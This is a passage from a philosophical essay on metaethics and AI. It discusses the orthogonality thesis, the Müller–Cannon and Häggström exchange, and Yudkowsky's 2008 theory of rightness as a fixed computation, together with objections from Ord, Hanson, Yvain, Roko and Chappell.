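A Kantian may answer that something that never thinks about what anyone ought to do is not an agent in the full sense, only a very effective machine. The philosopher David Enoch has asked why, if agency requires such thinking, anyone should care about being an agent rather than a "shmagent", which is much like an agent but lacks the commitments. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about any system that plans well, whether or not it is called an agent, so a Kantian could accept the thesis and still deny that these machines are agents.

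David Pearce, a British philosopher who campaigns for the abolition of suffering, bases his argument on experience rather than agency. He claims that suffering is intrinsically normative, meaning that the badness of agony is part of how it feels and not something we add by wishing it would stop. In his view, anyone who does not grasp this is missing an important fact about the world, so a paperclip maximiser that turned people into paperclips without hesitation would be less intelligent than it seemed.

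Pearce's argument is more promising than Gewirth's because it identifies something a paperclip maximiser might really not know. But this ignorance need not make it any worse at producing paperclips. It could predict everything that people in pain say and do without knowing what pain is like, and that is enough for intelligence as Bostrom defines it. Knowing what pain is like does not reliably make people kind either, and a torturer may rely on that knowledge. Pearce therefore also needs a reason why someone who feels that her own agony is bad must treat everyone's agony as bad. Indy, if he is possible, also casts some doubt on the earlier step, that anyone who feels agony feels that it is bad, since he feels pain on Tuesdays and does not mind it.

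### Two meanings of "intelligence"

A different objection grants that the thesis is true but only for a narrow kind of intelligence. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. Its second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means different things in each:

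- In the first premise it means *general* intelligence, the full range of human mental abilities and then more of them.
- In the second it means *instrumental* intelligence, skill at reaching whatever goal one already has.

An argument is invalid if a word changes meaning partway through. If the second premise is also about general intelligence, Müller and Cannon think it needs much more support, because general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. People who grew up wanting only to count sand could ask whether this was worth doing, and stop. It is unclear why a mind that surpassed us at everything could not or would not do the same.

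Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a machine could question its goal, but would have to judge it by some standard. A paperclip maximiser that considers preserving ecosystems instead will ask which goal leads to more paperclips, and will nearly always keep the one it has. It would switch, however, if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it adopted ecosystem preservation, and promised to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. In that case, changing its goal would lead to more paperclips.

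Müller and Cannon also complained that other writers let an imaginary machine that plays the board game Go realise that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but apparently not that killing them would be bad. Häggström answers that being able to consider a claim is different from being able to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent mind is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", then "killing all humans is bad, other things being equal" is false too.

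But this reply depends on defining "bad" by the machine's own goal, as Häggström points out. He also admits that another of his replies is somewhat circular. When someone suggested that the paperclip maximiser might come to see that another goal was worthier, he answered that in that case its goal had never simply been to maximise paperclips. This assumes that an intelligent mind can have such a fixed goal, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

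Even so, Müller and Cannon seem to make the thesis stronger than it is. They say it denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. Bostrom's thesis allows an agent to reflect freely and denies only that reflection must lead it to a particular goal. People sometimes revise their goals, but the thesis is about whether all sufficiently intelligent minds must. Häggström goes too far in the other direction when he suggests that human flexibility is a symptom of confusion. His best human example of wholehearted dedication is a heroin addict who robs his mother, but as Lewis noticed, an addict may wish he did not want the drug.

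*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) accepts the thesis and uses the word "wisdom" for what Müller and Cannon include in general intelligence. On this account, intelligence is the ability to pursue a given goal, and wisdom is the ability to judge whether the goal is worth pursuing. The distinction is useful to engineers, who now know there are two things to build. It does not answer Müller and Cannon's question, because they could say that a mind that surpassed people at *everything* would also have to surpass them in wisdom.

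### From "any goal is possible" to "no morality is objective"

Readers often take the paperclip maximiser to show that morality is not objective. The thought behind this needs more premises than people usually state:

1. If there were objective moral truths, every sufficiently intelligent mind could discover them.
2. Every mind that discovered them would act on them.
3. There could be minds of any level of intelligence that do not act morally.
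4. So there are no objective moral truths.

The orthogonality thesis supplies only the third line. Häggström identifies the same elements but argues in the opposite direction. He says that a superintelligent machine would give up paperclips for morality only if three contested views were all correct: that an objectively true morality exists, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and that learning it compels the agent to obey it. If the orthogonality thesis is true, at least one of these views is false, but we cannot infer which from the thesis.

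A realist can reject the first premise. Bostrom notes that there might be moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them. An agent could still be superb at planning but lack the faculty for understanding those facts, so he thinks his thesis is compatible with them.

The second premise is a very strong form of motivational internalism. The usual form requires only *some* motivation, and a machine could be somewhat motivated to spare us but much more strongly motivated to make paperclips. Only a machine that knew killing was wrong and felt no reluctance at all would conflict with the usual form. Externalists can accept even that machine. Railton's theory, for example, already allows for people like this, so a paperclip maximiser with a perfect knowledge of ethics poses no new problem for it.

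A realist can compare ethics with mathematics. The factors of 91 are objective, but knowing them gives most creatures no motive to scatter a heap of 91 pebbles. An engineer could also build a mind that refuses to believe 2 + 2 = 4, and nobody would conclude from this that arithmetic is a matter of opinion. Mathematical facts are objective even though they don't motivate everyone who knows them or convince everyone who considers them, and it is not obvious why ethics should be held to a different standard.

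The comparison doesn't help people who hope that moral truth will make machines good. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will come to agree about values. It adds that if the AI is also a genuine moral agent, it will align with the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But the same paper says that we can break moral laws, unlike physical laws, and that praise and blame depend on this ability. An agent could therefore know the moral laws and still break them, so agreement about values would not settle how it behaved. Obedience could also be unwelcome. Häggström recalls Bostrom's suggestion, in a 2014 book, that if the true morality demanded as much pleasure as possible, an obedient superintelligence might turn all available matter, including human brains, into something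 that produced pleasure more efficiently.

So a realist can accept that a mind could have any ultimate goal, if she does not expect moral truths to motivate everyone who learns them. Smith cannot accept this as easily, because he made moral facts depend on convergence among fully rational agents, but he can say that the paperclip maximiser is highly intelligent without being fully rational. Parfit similarly held that the man who ignores Tuesdays is not fully rational, which Street denied. Building a paperclip maximiser would not settle their disagreement, because all three could agree on everything the machine did and still disagree about whether it was rational.

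## July and August 2008: rightness as one fixed computation

Yudkowsky denied that any argument could persuade every possible mind, so he could not explain "right" as whatever all minds would agree on. He also needed an explanation he could use, because he hoped to build an artificial intelligence that would do what was right. He gave his explanation in *The Meaning of Right* in late July 2008. In August he restated it in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, because he thought the philosopher Toby Ord had summarised it incorrectly.

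He starts with the factual question of how human brains come to label some acts "right", hoping this will make it easier to say what rightness is.

### From the outcome back to the act

If pressing a button pulls a string that throws a switch that saves a child from a train, rightness passes backward in time, from the child's survival to pressing the button. Yudkowsky had once been ready to doubt nearly everything about morality, including whether human life had value, but he had never thought to doubt this. It is hard even to make sense of a morality on which we should save the child and pull the string, but not throw the switch or press the button. He thinks this also holds for people who believe in duties, since anyone with a duty to save the child has a duty to press the button.

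Ord objected with a case in which the only way to press the button is to shoot someone who will then fall on it. The child's need does not make the shooting right. Ord thought it better to look forward, compare whole courses of action and choose the best. Yudkowsky replied that wrongness passes backward from the shooting just as rightness passes backward from the rescue, and that the wrongness is greater. This answers the objection but changes the account, because amounts of value now pass backward, and an act is right only if its rightness outweighs its wrongness. Philosophers do not usually use "right" for something that comes in amounts.

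Rightness that passes backward from an outcome to the action that causes it also has to start somewhere. Suppose a stranger tells you to hand over your wallet because he will then have your money, which he should have. If you don't ask why he should have it, he can justify taking your money just by asserting that he should. A general rule can make an outcome right, as when "it is better for any child to live" implies that it is better for Stephanie to live. But someone can then ask what makes the rule right, and if rightness came only from other rightness, nothing would ever have become right.

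Yudkowsky argues that anyone who denies that morality is just "do whatever Emperor Ming says" must already know something about morality, even a sceptic who claims that we know nothing about it. In *Could Anything Be Right?* he imagines a morality that people cannot perceive and that no argument would lead them to adopt. He asks what would make it a morality, rather than a stone tablet inscribed with "Thou shalt murder" and no reason. He infers that when people talk about what is right, they are talking about what their brains would recognise as right.

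This is a good answer to someone who claims to know nothing about morality. It is less effective against a realist who thinks we know part of the moral truth and might be unable to learn the rest. She can accept that we recognise some right acts without accepting that we could recognise them all.

### A machine that labels acts

Some planning programs search forward from the present to find situations they could reach, and backward from the goal to find situations that lead to it. When the two searches meet, the program has a plan. Yudkowsky suggests that "could" and "should" are what these two searches feel like to a creature that carries them out.

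He imagines a simple machine for saving children's lives. It puts a flag, "leads-to-child-living", on every situation in which the child lives, and then on every situation that leads to a flagged one. When the flag reaches a series of acts that the machine can perform, the machine performs them. It would work just as well if the programmer named the flag "Xybliz".

Whether the flag lands on "jump in the air" depends partly on the world, since jumping might happen to stop the train. It also depends on logic, because in a world where jumping does stop the train, a backward search from the child's survival must arrive at jumping. Even then, the machine may never jump, since stomping its left foot might work too. An observer therefore could not find out everything the flag applies to by watching the machine.

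People can also notice patterns in their own labels. Hunters who were glad of a waterskin on three hunts may decide that taking one is generally a good idea, so they don't have to work it out again before the fourth. Yudkowsky guesses, without offering experimental evidence, that evolution reused an older ability to reason about properties of objects, such as whether brightly coloured animals tend to be poisonous. That would explain why rightness seems to be a property of acts.

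### Seventeen objects, remainder two

Yudkowsky uses an example from arithmetic to answer the objection that, if the label comes from a process in the brain, it is a mistake to treat rightness as a property of acts. He imagines people whose brains automatically register the remainder when the number of objects in a group is divided by five. They cannot count and have never heard of division. Seventeen objects leave a remainder of 2, so a group of seventeen seems to them to have something in common with a group of two. They have a word for this quality, and four other words for the remainders 0, 1, 3 and 4.

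They might wrongly suppose that the objects carry this quality as they might carry an electric charge. But when one of them says that the seventeen objects have the same quality as two objects, he is right, and he would be wrong to say it of eighteen. They could even discover laws, such as that any group that leaves 7 on division by ten leaves 2 on division by five. Yudkowsky concludes that a property can be real without being a basic part of the physical world, as long as there is a definite way to compute it.

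The example shows that "right" *could* name a property of this kind. It does so only if human brains compute something definite enough, and Yudkowsky says only that the computation must be "stable—more or less". The example also lacks the feature that troubled Mackie, because the remainder of seventeen gives nobody a reason to act.

Yudkowsky responds separately to people who conclude that nothing matters because physical things have no value written on them. He thinks they are mistaking a missing label for a label that reads zero. Someone who wants to save lives can keep doing so after learning how her brain represents the matter, because she never needed a label on the atoms as a reason.

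### The function that "right" stands for

In the child-saving machine, "should" stands for "leads to the child living". Yudkowsky says that in a human being it stands for a much longer function, which covers whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, whether justice has been done, and many other considerations. We use this function all day, but nobody can write it out, any more than we can list the neurons in our own brains.

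The function also includes the arguments that would change a person's values if she heard them, which lets Yudkowsky call slavery an error. If "right" referred only to a slaveholder's values at the time, a slaveholder with no false beliefs about his slaves would not have been mistaken. But if it also covers arguments that would have changed his values, his opinions were a poor approximation to a standard he already held.

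The function is one-place, so it takes an act or situation as input but not the person judging it. When Yudkowsky imagines taking the pill that makes killing a terminal value, he changes the situation but applies the same function to it, so the killings are still wrong. He says he might well commit them, but something other than morality would then be controlling his actions.

People's preferences can still matter, because the moral function takes them into account as part of the situation. Yudkowsky said that if he came to prefer almonds to walnuts, it would be right for him to choose praline ice cream over rocky road. Every answer he gives also depends on his brain, but only in the way a calculator's answer to 2 + 3 depends on its transistors, which are not part of the sum.

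This leaves open how much weight the function gives a killer's new taste for killing. Under Railton's formula, a killing could be right if enough people craved it strongly enough. Yudkowsky's function might avoid this by giving cruel pleasures no weight, but he cannot show that it does, because nobody can write the function out.

Several philosophers have compared this treatment of moral words to rigid designation. In *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky says that he does not see it that way himself. The comparison is natural, though, because he applies the same standard to every imagined situation. (Whether this avoids relativism, or only hides the speaker inside the function, soon became the main dispute about his view.)

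### Why happiness is good

Yudkowsky describes two things people can learn when they ask why an event was right. They can learn what happened, for example that a child survived. Or, if they already know all the facts, they can work out how a complicated moral argument applies to those facts.

But if someone asks why happiness is good, and we replace "good" with what it stands for, the question becomes why happiness matches happiness + survival + justice + individuality and so on. Yudkowsky says this is like asking why 4 = 4, whereas the earlier cases were like asking why 2 + 2 = 4. The comparison is a little loose, because happiness is only one item in the sum. Asking why 2 appears in "2 + 2" would be closer, though there is very little to explain in either case.

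Yudkowsky answers Moore's open question argument in the same way. When Moore's followers ask whether acts that satisfy this huge function are really right, he replies that "right" and "that function" refer to the same computation. If both were written out in full, the result would be A = A. The question seems open because nobody can write them out, and because anyone judging the function has to use her own sense of rightness, which is that function.

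He has another explanation for the sense that something is missing. Any single part of rightness can be outweighed by another. It would not be right to pull the child off the tracks if doing so would leave everyone on Earth unable to love. Rightness could be everything on the list taken together, but people notice that no single item is the whole of it and infer that it must lie beyond the list.

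This reply to Moore gives a reason why a correct analysis would be hard to recognise, and for the same reason nobody can check it. An expressivist could also accept that people use such a function to decide what to favour, but deny that "right" describes its output.

### The machine that changes its programmer

Ord summarised the view as follows: "I should X" means that I would attempt to X if I were fully informed. By "fully informed" he meant having all the relevant facts and the best philosophical arguments. This puts Yudkowsky close to Railton and Smith. Yudkowsky's reply starts with a machine whose builders try to give it the principle "Do what I want", and end up with one that scores possible futures like this:

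| | 20 units of X exist | 30 units of Y exist |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer weakly desires X | 20 | 0 |
| The programmer strongly desires Y | 0 | 60 |

The machine earns one point for each unit of something the programmer weakly desires and two for each unit of something he strongly desires. At first he weakly desires X, which is hard to obtain. The machine could produce 20 units of X and score 20, or it could change him so that he craves Y, which might be iron atoms, and make 30 units of Y for a score of 60. It will change him because that scores higher. Yudkowsky thinks such a machine would destroy the world.

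He considers some repairs. If the score were capped, the machine would still have a reason to make the programmer want whatever it could most certainly supply. If the builders forbade it to change the programmer at all, it could not speak to him, because conversation changes people. If they forbade only certain methods, it would look for others.

The machine wrongly counts any future as good if the people in it have what they want. We do not judge futures that way. If somebody offered to make us crave a cheap metal and then give us plenty of it, we would refuse, because we care about things like our friends' safety, not about having desires that are easy to satisfy.

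The machine is only a limited objection to Ord's summary. Suppose the builders told it to do what the programmer, *as he is now*, would attempt if he were fully informed. Changing him later would not change that standard, so it would not help the machine meet it. The table refutes theories on which what is right varies with what people come to want, but not a version of Ord's summary that refers only to a person's actual present self.

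### Two calculators

Yudkowsky's other comparison applies even to that version. When someone presses "2", "+" and "3" on an ordinary calculator, it computes 2 + 3. He imagines a strange calculator that instead computes what it will display when someone presses those keys. Unlike the ordinary calculator, the strange one cannot make a mistake, because whatever it displays is the correct answer, even if it displays 40.

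If a person's moral question were "What will I decide to do?", whatever she decided would be right, as with the strange calculator. But people worry about deciding wrongly. Yudkowsky thinks they are asking one long question about how to keep their friends and their people safe, how to give everyone more fun, and perhaps a thousand other things. On his account, "I should X" means that X answers this question.

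Ord's summary, by contrast, is about what the person herself would do under better conditions. A perfect calculator given 2 + 3 would display 5 because the sum is 5. Similarly, a fully informed person might attempt all and only the right acts without thereby making them right. If Yudkowsky is correct, Ord's summary picks out the right acts but reverses the explanation, like the claim that pious things are pious because the gods love them.

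One reader asked how anyone could answer such a long list of questions about an act. Saying "no" to somebody might leave one person with less fun and several others with more. The function gives no answer unless it also weighs these considerations against one another. Yudkowsky presumably thinks the brain does the weighing, but he lists what matters without saying how much each item counts.

People also do not know exactly what their question is. Yudkowsky imagines an ordinary calculator that can build another machine but cannot examine its own transistors. If it built the new machine to output whatever the calculator itself outputs, it would repeat the strange calculator's mistake. It needs a machine that examines its transistors, finds the sum they compute, and does that sum. Likewise, a machine that served human beings would study their brains to discover their question, not to predict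 and satisfy whatever they end up wanting. In 2008 Yudkowsky was still working out how to build such a machine.

### Whether the ideal judge comes back

Yudkowsky's function includes the arguments that would sway a person. He also says that two people arguing about what is right are arguing over their approximations to what they would come to believe if they knew every fact and had a million years to think. This is hard to distinguish from consulting an idealised version of each person.

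He cannot easily leave the arguments out, because a slaveholder with accurate factual beliefs would then be making no mistake. But if he includes them, what is right depends partly on how people would react to them, whereas the answer to 2 + 3 doesn't depend on how a calculator would respond to a proof. The comparison with an ordinary calculator is therefore weakest for the part of the function that allows for moral progress.

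Yudkowsky could reply that the standard's starting point stays fixed. He allows that arguments may change a person's terminal values, and even her view of what counts as an argument, as long as all these changes come from that starting point. A pill is not an argument, so its effects do not count. This distinguishes his view from one on which rightness follows whatever a person wants. But the version of Ord's summary that refers to a person's actual present self has a fixed starting point too. The two views may well agree about which acts are right and differ only about why.

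Both also have trouble if the result depends on the order in which someone hears the arguments. Suppose a woman will hear two good arguments about eating meat, and whichever she hears first will convince her that the other is worthless. Her starting point then leads to two different moralities. A philosopher who commented on a later post in Yudkowsky's series thought such cases might be very common. If so, there may be few facts about what anybody's function is. Yudkowsky had allowed for some of this by saying that present values approximate an ideal morality "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent".

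The same philosopher worried that, on Yudkowsky's account, nobody could be stubbornly wrong. If no argument can move a man, his contradictory opinions seem to be part of his true morality. Yudkowsky could answer that the man's starting point lies earlier, before he stopped responding to arguments. But then Yudkowsky would need to say how much earlier, and why not earlier still, before the man acquired the values we think are good.

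Another reader questioned why a better-informed self should have any authority. He said that if hearing every argument would lead him to devote his life to cleaning outhouses, he would not defer to that version of himself: "He's not in charge, I am." Rosati had made much the same complaint about fully informed selves. Yudkowsky has only a partial answer, which is that the reader already cares about the considerations behind those arguments, though not necessarily about what they would lead him to do.

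### Judging values by values

If the standard for assessing our values is itself among our values, the assessment looks circular. Yudkowsky accepts the circularity but denies that it makes every moral opinion safe from criticism. A man who says that interracial marriage disgusts him, and that this is his moral intuition, has only reported an intuition. Someone who answers that such a marriage hurts nobody if both partners consent is *using* hers, and her argument may overturn his. No general rule requires us to trust our intuitions, and we can criticise any one of them using the others.

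Yudkowsky compares this with induction, the practice of expecting observed patterns to continue. The usual reason for trusting induction is that it has worked so far, but that reason is itself inductive. Someone who expects patterns to break could likewise answer that her method's constant failure in the past is an excellent reason to expect it to work next time. Each method supports itself, and we do not give up induction for that reason. He recommends that people examine their moral beliefs as they examine their factual ones, using everything they currently believe.

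In *No License To Be Human*, he says moral reasoning is similar to reasoning about facts but not exactly analogous. He argues that a method is not good merely because it can examine itself and approve. He says his own way of reasoning about facts works because it is inductive, but admits that he says this as an inductive reasoner. He also denies that making one's decisions consistent is enough to make them right. Even if the pebble sorters reflected until their view of heaps was perfectly consistent, sorting pebbles would still not be the right way to spend a life.

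If the woman who expects patterns to break builds a bridge out of a material that has always snapped, the bridge falls. She may learn nothing from this, but she has failed at something she was trying to do. A pebble sorter who makes a heap of 13, by contrast, gets exactly the heap he wanted. So although the comparison shows that circularity alone does not discredit moral reasoning, since it would discredit science as well, it does not show that moral reasoning has anything like induction's record of success.

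### What the brain's output would have to match

The economist Robin Hanson wrote the first comment on *The Meaning of Right*. He asked Yudkowsky for a short summary, and asked whether moral arguments sway us to *act* or only to agree that an act is "moral", even if we don't do it. In the first case, Hanson said, morality is what we would want after thinking everything through. In the second, he wanted to know what we are agreeing to.

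Yudkowsky accepted that he owed readers a summary. He added that there should be a separate word for the values that concern other people and that we expect others to share to some extent. He said these values do not always determine what we decide to do. This seems to favour the second alternative, since it means people can judge that something is moral and do something else, but it leaves open what the judgment is about.

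Yudkowsky's theory implies that a moral judgment is about whether the act satisfies the function. A later critic took Hanson's question further, arguing that the brain's output can be called accurate only if the brain is computing some fact about the world. The function cannot simply be whatever the brain does, because then the brain could never be wrong, like a calculator whose every answer counts as correct.

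Later in August, Yudkowsky used another calculator example to explain error. A hundred calculators multiply 19 by 103, and most display 1,957. A cosmic ray hits a transistor in one of them, and it displays 1,959. Its electrons still obey the laws of physics, but we call the answer wrong because we had a particular calculation in mind and the machine is no longer doing it. Similarly, a person judges wrongly when her brain departs from the abstract function it normally carries out, perhaps because she is tired or has overlooked something.

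One reader replied that we can check a multiplication by laying out 103 rows of 19 pebbles and counting them, whereas in ethics we can only consult more calculators. If ninety out of a hundred calculators had added ten to the answer, we would have no pebbles with which to detect the error. Yudkowsky could say that a long enough proof would serve the same purpose as the pebbles, but in ethics, what counts as a good proof is part of the function in dispute.

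It is also unclear which function a brain computes. An engineer decides what a calculator is for, so we know which of its outputs are faults. Nobody designed the brain to compute rightness, and natural selection favoured whatever spread genes. A slaveholder's brain might be making errors in computing the same function as ours, or it might be computing a different function, and its physical workings may be consistent with both descriptions. We could decide by asking which of his judgments he would withdraw as mistakes after learning more and thinking longer. But this brings us back to Hanson's first alternative, that morality is what we would want if we had thought everything through.

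### How close this is to Jackson

In a 2011 interview with the mathematical physicist John Baez, Yudkowsky said his metaethics was closest to "analytic descriptivism or moral functionalism". He used Jackson's phrase "mature folk morality" when describing what he would want a very powerful AI to do. He later said he had worked out his position by himself when he needed it for AI, and then looked for the philosophers nearest to it. He thought their versions were never quite right and rested on different premises.

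Yudkowsky's view has much in common with Jackson's. Both hold that moral words name a property that non-moral words could in principle express, and that people can follow a standard without being able to state it. Both also let future reflection correct present opinion, Jackson through the morality that people would reach after debate and Yudkowsky through the arguments that would sway them.

Jackson locates the standard in moral opinions that people share and pass on, while Yudkowsky locates it in human brains. Jackson and Pettit describe parents who point out examples of good and bad conduct, show what behaviour these judgments call for, and teach their children how to reason with moral words. For Yudkowsky, upbringing and argument work on machinery that evolution has already provided. A person who grew up without moral language could therefore have the function Yudkowsky describes but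 no word for it. On Jackson's view, it is harder to say what standard such a person would have.

Jackson and Yudkowsky also differ on motivation. Jackson defines rightness partly through output clauses, which connect moral beliefs with conduct. Yudkowsky's function is mainly about what happens to people. His child-saving machine acts automatically on its label, but he does not make this part of the label's meaning, and he says that after the pill something other than morality would control his actions.

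Jackson and Yudkowsky also answer Moore's argument differently. Jackson thinks we still have to discover which property plays the rightness role. Yudkowsky thinks the statement linking "right" to the function would be completely trivial if we could write it out. Jackson's answer more easily explains why moral philosophers seem to be making discoveries. Yudkowsky can reply that working out the value of an enormous function is also a discovery, as it is in mathematics.

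Jackson and Pettit consider the objection that people arguing about whether intentional killing is ever permissible outside self-defence use "permissible" with the same meaning throughout, so its meaning cannot depend on how the argument turns out. Jackson and Pettit answer that what someone asserts with a word always depends on what the word means, and that it is hard to see what could give moral words their meaning if the clauses do not. Yudkowsky might seem well placed to make the objection, because he talks of a fixed question, which can stay the same while people change their answers. But his function includes arguments that nobody has heard yet, so on his view too, what people meant at the start of a debate depends partly on how it ends.

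## 2008 to 2013: relativism or objective morality

Many people who read Yudkowsky's theory in 2008 liked it and thought it was moral relativism. He had used "right" to name a function that human brains happen to compute, and he accepted that other minds might compute something else and never care about ours. He denied being a relativist and described his metaethics as "real and objective, just not universal".

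One critic replied by citing Wikipedia's definition of ethical objectivism, under which the truth of a moral judgment does not depend on the beliefs or feelings of any person or group. Yudkowsky could accept that definition. On his account, killing is wrong because of what it does to people, whatever anyone thinks of it. But human feelings helped single out the function that classifies killing as wrong, and his critics thought this made the theory relativist.

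### Three systems of arithmetic

Yudkowsky replied in *No License To Be Human* by comparing moral reasoning with three systems of arithmetic. A system is *sound* if everything it proves is true.

- Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. It proves things about numbers, one deduction at a time.
- PA+1 has the same axioms plus the assumption that PA is sound.
- Self-PA has the same axioms plus the assumption that Self-PA itself is sound.

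PA+1 can prove things that PA cannot, for example that no proof in PA ends in 1 = 2. Self-PA, which seems only slightly stronger, can prove anything, including 1 = 2. This follows from a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. The proof uses a sentence, L, which amounts to "If Self-PA proves L, then 1 = 2".

1. Suppose Self-PA can prove L. It can then check its own proof, and so prove that it proves L. Combining this with L gives a proof that 1 = 2.
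2. Self-PA assumes that whatever it proves is true. So if it can prove L, then 1 = 2.
3. That conclusion is L itself, so Self-PA has now proved L.
4. By step 2, 1 = 2.

Step 2 cannot be done in PA, because PA lacks the assumption that whatever it proves is true. PA+1 includes that assumption only for PA. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* describes a later result by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, that a reasoner who insists on formal proof can trust only reasoners that use strictly weaker systems than its own.

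In the moral version, someone like PA pulls a child off the tracks because the child will live. Someone like PA+1 can also say in general terms that saving lives and making people happy are good reasons for acting. Someone like Self-PA thinks her conclusions are right because she reached them, and could defend any conclusion that way. Yudkowsky hoped that his trust in his own reasoning was like PA+1's.

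The analogy is much looser than the theorem. Someone who believes that whatever humans approve of is right cannot derive 1 = 2 from that belief, and her morality may be consistent. But the comparison shows the difference between using a standard and citing the fact that one uses it. A proof in PA does not need a step showing that the theorem is provable in PA, and the pebble sorters want heaps to be prime whether or not pebble sorters approve of them.

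Yudkowsky used maps to explain why consistency does not make a set of values correct. Five people who survey the same city should draw maps that agree, because there is only one city. But someone who stays at home, invents a map and copies it four times will also have five maps that agree. He thought reflection improves us only because we began with a rough instinct for induction and a concern for things like happiness. He described both as gifts, though he added that the moral one looks like a gift only to someone who already cares about morality.

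The philosopher Richard Chappell asked in a comment whether the same was true of the gift of good reasoning. The question is awkward for Yudkowsky, who wants to say that people who reject induction are mistaken but that the pebble sorters are merely interested in something else. If good reasoning is just the kind we happen to call good, the people who reject induction are not mistaken either. If it is good for some further reason, then morality seems to lack something that induction has.

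### The case for "h-right"

Several readers wanted Yudkowsky to call the human standard "h-right", to match "p-right", his label for the pebble sorters' standard. He refused because "h-right" suggests that being human is what makes an act right. He also regretted using "p-right", since the pebble sorters are interested in prime numbers, not in another kind of rightness.

Yvain, one of the readers who had suggested "h-right", thought the theory was brilliant but could not see how it avoided relativism. He imagined an umpire who settles every close call in favour of the New York Yankees. A second umpire always follows Rulebook X, which he wrote himself and which tells him to settle close calls the same way. The second umpire can truthfully say that his calls are correct by the rulebook and that the rulebook never mentions his opinions, but he is no fairer than the first. Yvain thought Yudkowsky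 had done something similar by referring moral questions to a function he chose because it matched what human beings believe.

Yvain proposed that a belief is absolutely true if people pick it out from all possible beliefs because it corresponds to reality. If they pick it for some other reason, it is true only relative to that reason. By this test, "2 + 2 = 4" is absolutely true, because people use Peano arithmetic for its fit with how objects behave when we count them. "Carrots taste bad" is true only relative to Yvain's opinions, since nobody else has any reason to consult them.

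The test is too strict, because it confuses people's reasons for being interested in a subject with what makes claims about that subject true. The pebble sorters care about prime numbers only because of the kind of creatures they are, but 91 is divisible by 7, and not just relative to pebble sorters. The umpire example is a better argument. His calls are unfair because baseball already has rules he is supposed to follow, and Rulebook X is not those rules. If there were a moral standard independent of human beings, Yudkowsky's function might be a biased substitute for it in the same way, but he thinks there is no such standard. Yvain's example therefore shows how the theory could be biased, but not that it is.

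Another commenter on *No License To Be Human*, Roko, complained that Yudkowsky was using "right" as the name of a constant. Physicists who measure the speed of light and call the result *c* can find out that an earlier figure was wrong, but someone who defines *c* as 300,000,000 can't, and will reject any suggestion that it is really 299,792,458. Roko thought most people use "right" as a variable that holds the answer to the question of how to live, whatever that turns out to be. A reader replied that Yudkowsky had never written out the number. His lists of values end in "etcetera", which is like giving *c* to one significant digit, so there is plenty left to discover and to be wrong about. This is true, but a person who knows only the first digit of a constant is still ignorant of a particular number, and Roko was asking why it should be that number rather than another.

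### A rigid word and a parochial choice

In 2010 the dispute resumed on Less Wrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had founded. One critic now accepted that "right" was rigid, so that changing human beings would not change what was right. He said that if he was making a mistake, it was not the one that *No License To Be Human* warned against. He objected that "right" named one very particular function out of an enormous number. In his view, Yudkowsky had looked at human brains as they happen to be, liked what he found, and reserved the name "right" for it. Lewis had doubted for much the same reason that a rigid word could remove the worry that our values are arbitrary.

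The critic called this the charge of chauvinism. Yudkowsky had written a story about aliens who think eating babies is good. The critic thought that if someone asks why we should do what we prefer rather than what the aliens prefer, the honest answer is "because that's what we prefer". He suspected that people dislike this answer because it would also seem to let one human culture override another.

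Yudkowsky gave a different answer, which was that children should live, be happy and have fun. It does not mention human beings. He finds it compelling because of how his brain works, but he does not offer his brain as a reason for saving anyone. If he did, he said, he would be a relativist, and would have to agree that eating babies would be right if we wanted to do it. (From 2012 he developed the related claim that moral truths are a kind of logical truth.)

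His answer separates the reason for saving a child from the cause of our accepting that reason, a distinction the critics had already granted. But the aliens can give the same answer, since "Babies should be eaten" does not mention the aliens either.

Yudkowsky held that the aliens would not be contradicting us, because it would be a mistake to translate their word as "morality". A commenter objected with a hypothetical case in which English speakers think morality is about protecting freedom and Spaniards think it is about honouring family duties. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, the Spanish word *ética* would not mean "ethics", and the two peoples would have nothing to disagree about. Another commenter pointed out that defenders of slavery could have used the same argument to dismiss abolitionists as talking about something other than morality.

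Yudkowsky can treat the human cases differently if Spaniards, English speakers, slaveholders and abolitionists all compute roughly the same function. They are then talking about the same thing, and some of them are wrong about it. But this means that whether someone has made a moral error or been mistranslated depends on how alike human minds are. Even a translator who knew both languages perfectly would not know whether two people were disagreeing. A reader had already objected in 2008 that people can share all their complex evolved machinery and still differ morally because of culture and temperament.

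### What desires do in Chappell's reading

In 2011 Chappell summarised the theory in two claims:

1. "Right" means, roughly, "promotes X, Y and Z", where X, Y and Z are things like survival and happiness.
2. "Right" has this meaning because the speaker, perhaps after some idealisation, desires X, Y and Z.

On this reading, a speaker's desires determine what "right" refers to, but they aren't part of what it refers to. If Chappell had the ultimate values of a serial killer, he would speak a slightly different language, in which "Murder is right" would be true. But murder would still be wrong, because we describe that situation in our own language. He and we would not really be disagreeing, since we would mean different things by "right".

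Chappell saw several advantages in this theory. It implies that nobody can make an outcome right by making people want it, as the machine that changes its programmer tries to do. It treats moral claims as being about survival and happiness, as they seem to be, rather than about the speaker. It also needs nothing beyond the natural world. One commenter complained that Chappell's summary left out the computation, since Yudkowsky's "right" refers to a long calculation rather than a settled list of goods. Chappell replied that this gives people more ways to be mistaken about what their values imply but does not change the structure of the theory.

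Chappell's main objection was that, under this theory, people with different ultimate values could not disagree about what is right. Suppose Bob opposes abortion and Jane supports it, and neither would change their mind whatever they learned. If their ultimate values differ, "permissible" stands for one function when Bob uses it and another when Jane does, and they may both be speaking truly. Chappell compared this to one person saying "I am tall" and another answering "No, I am not tall", where the two are talking past each other. Bob and Jane, however, seem to disagree about abortion.

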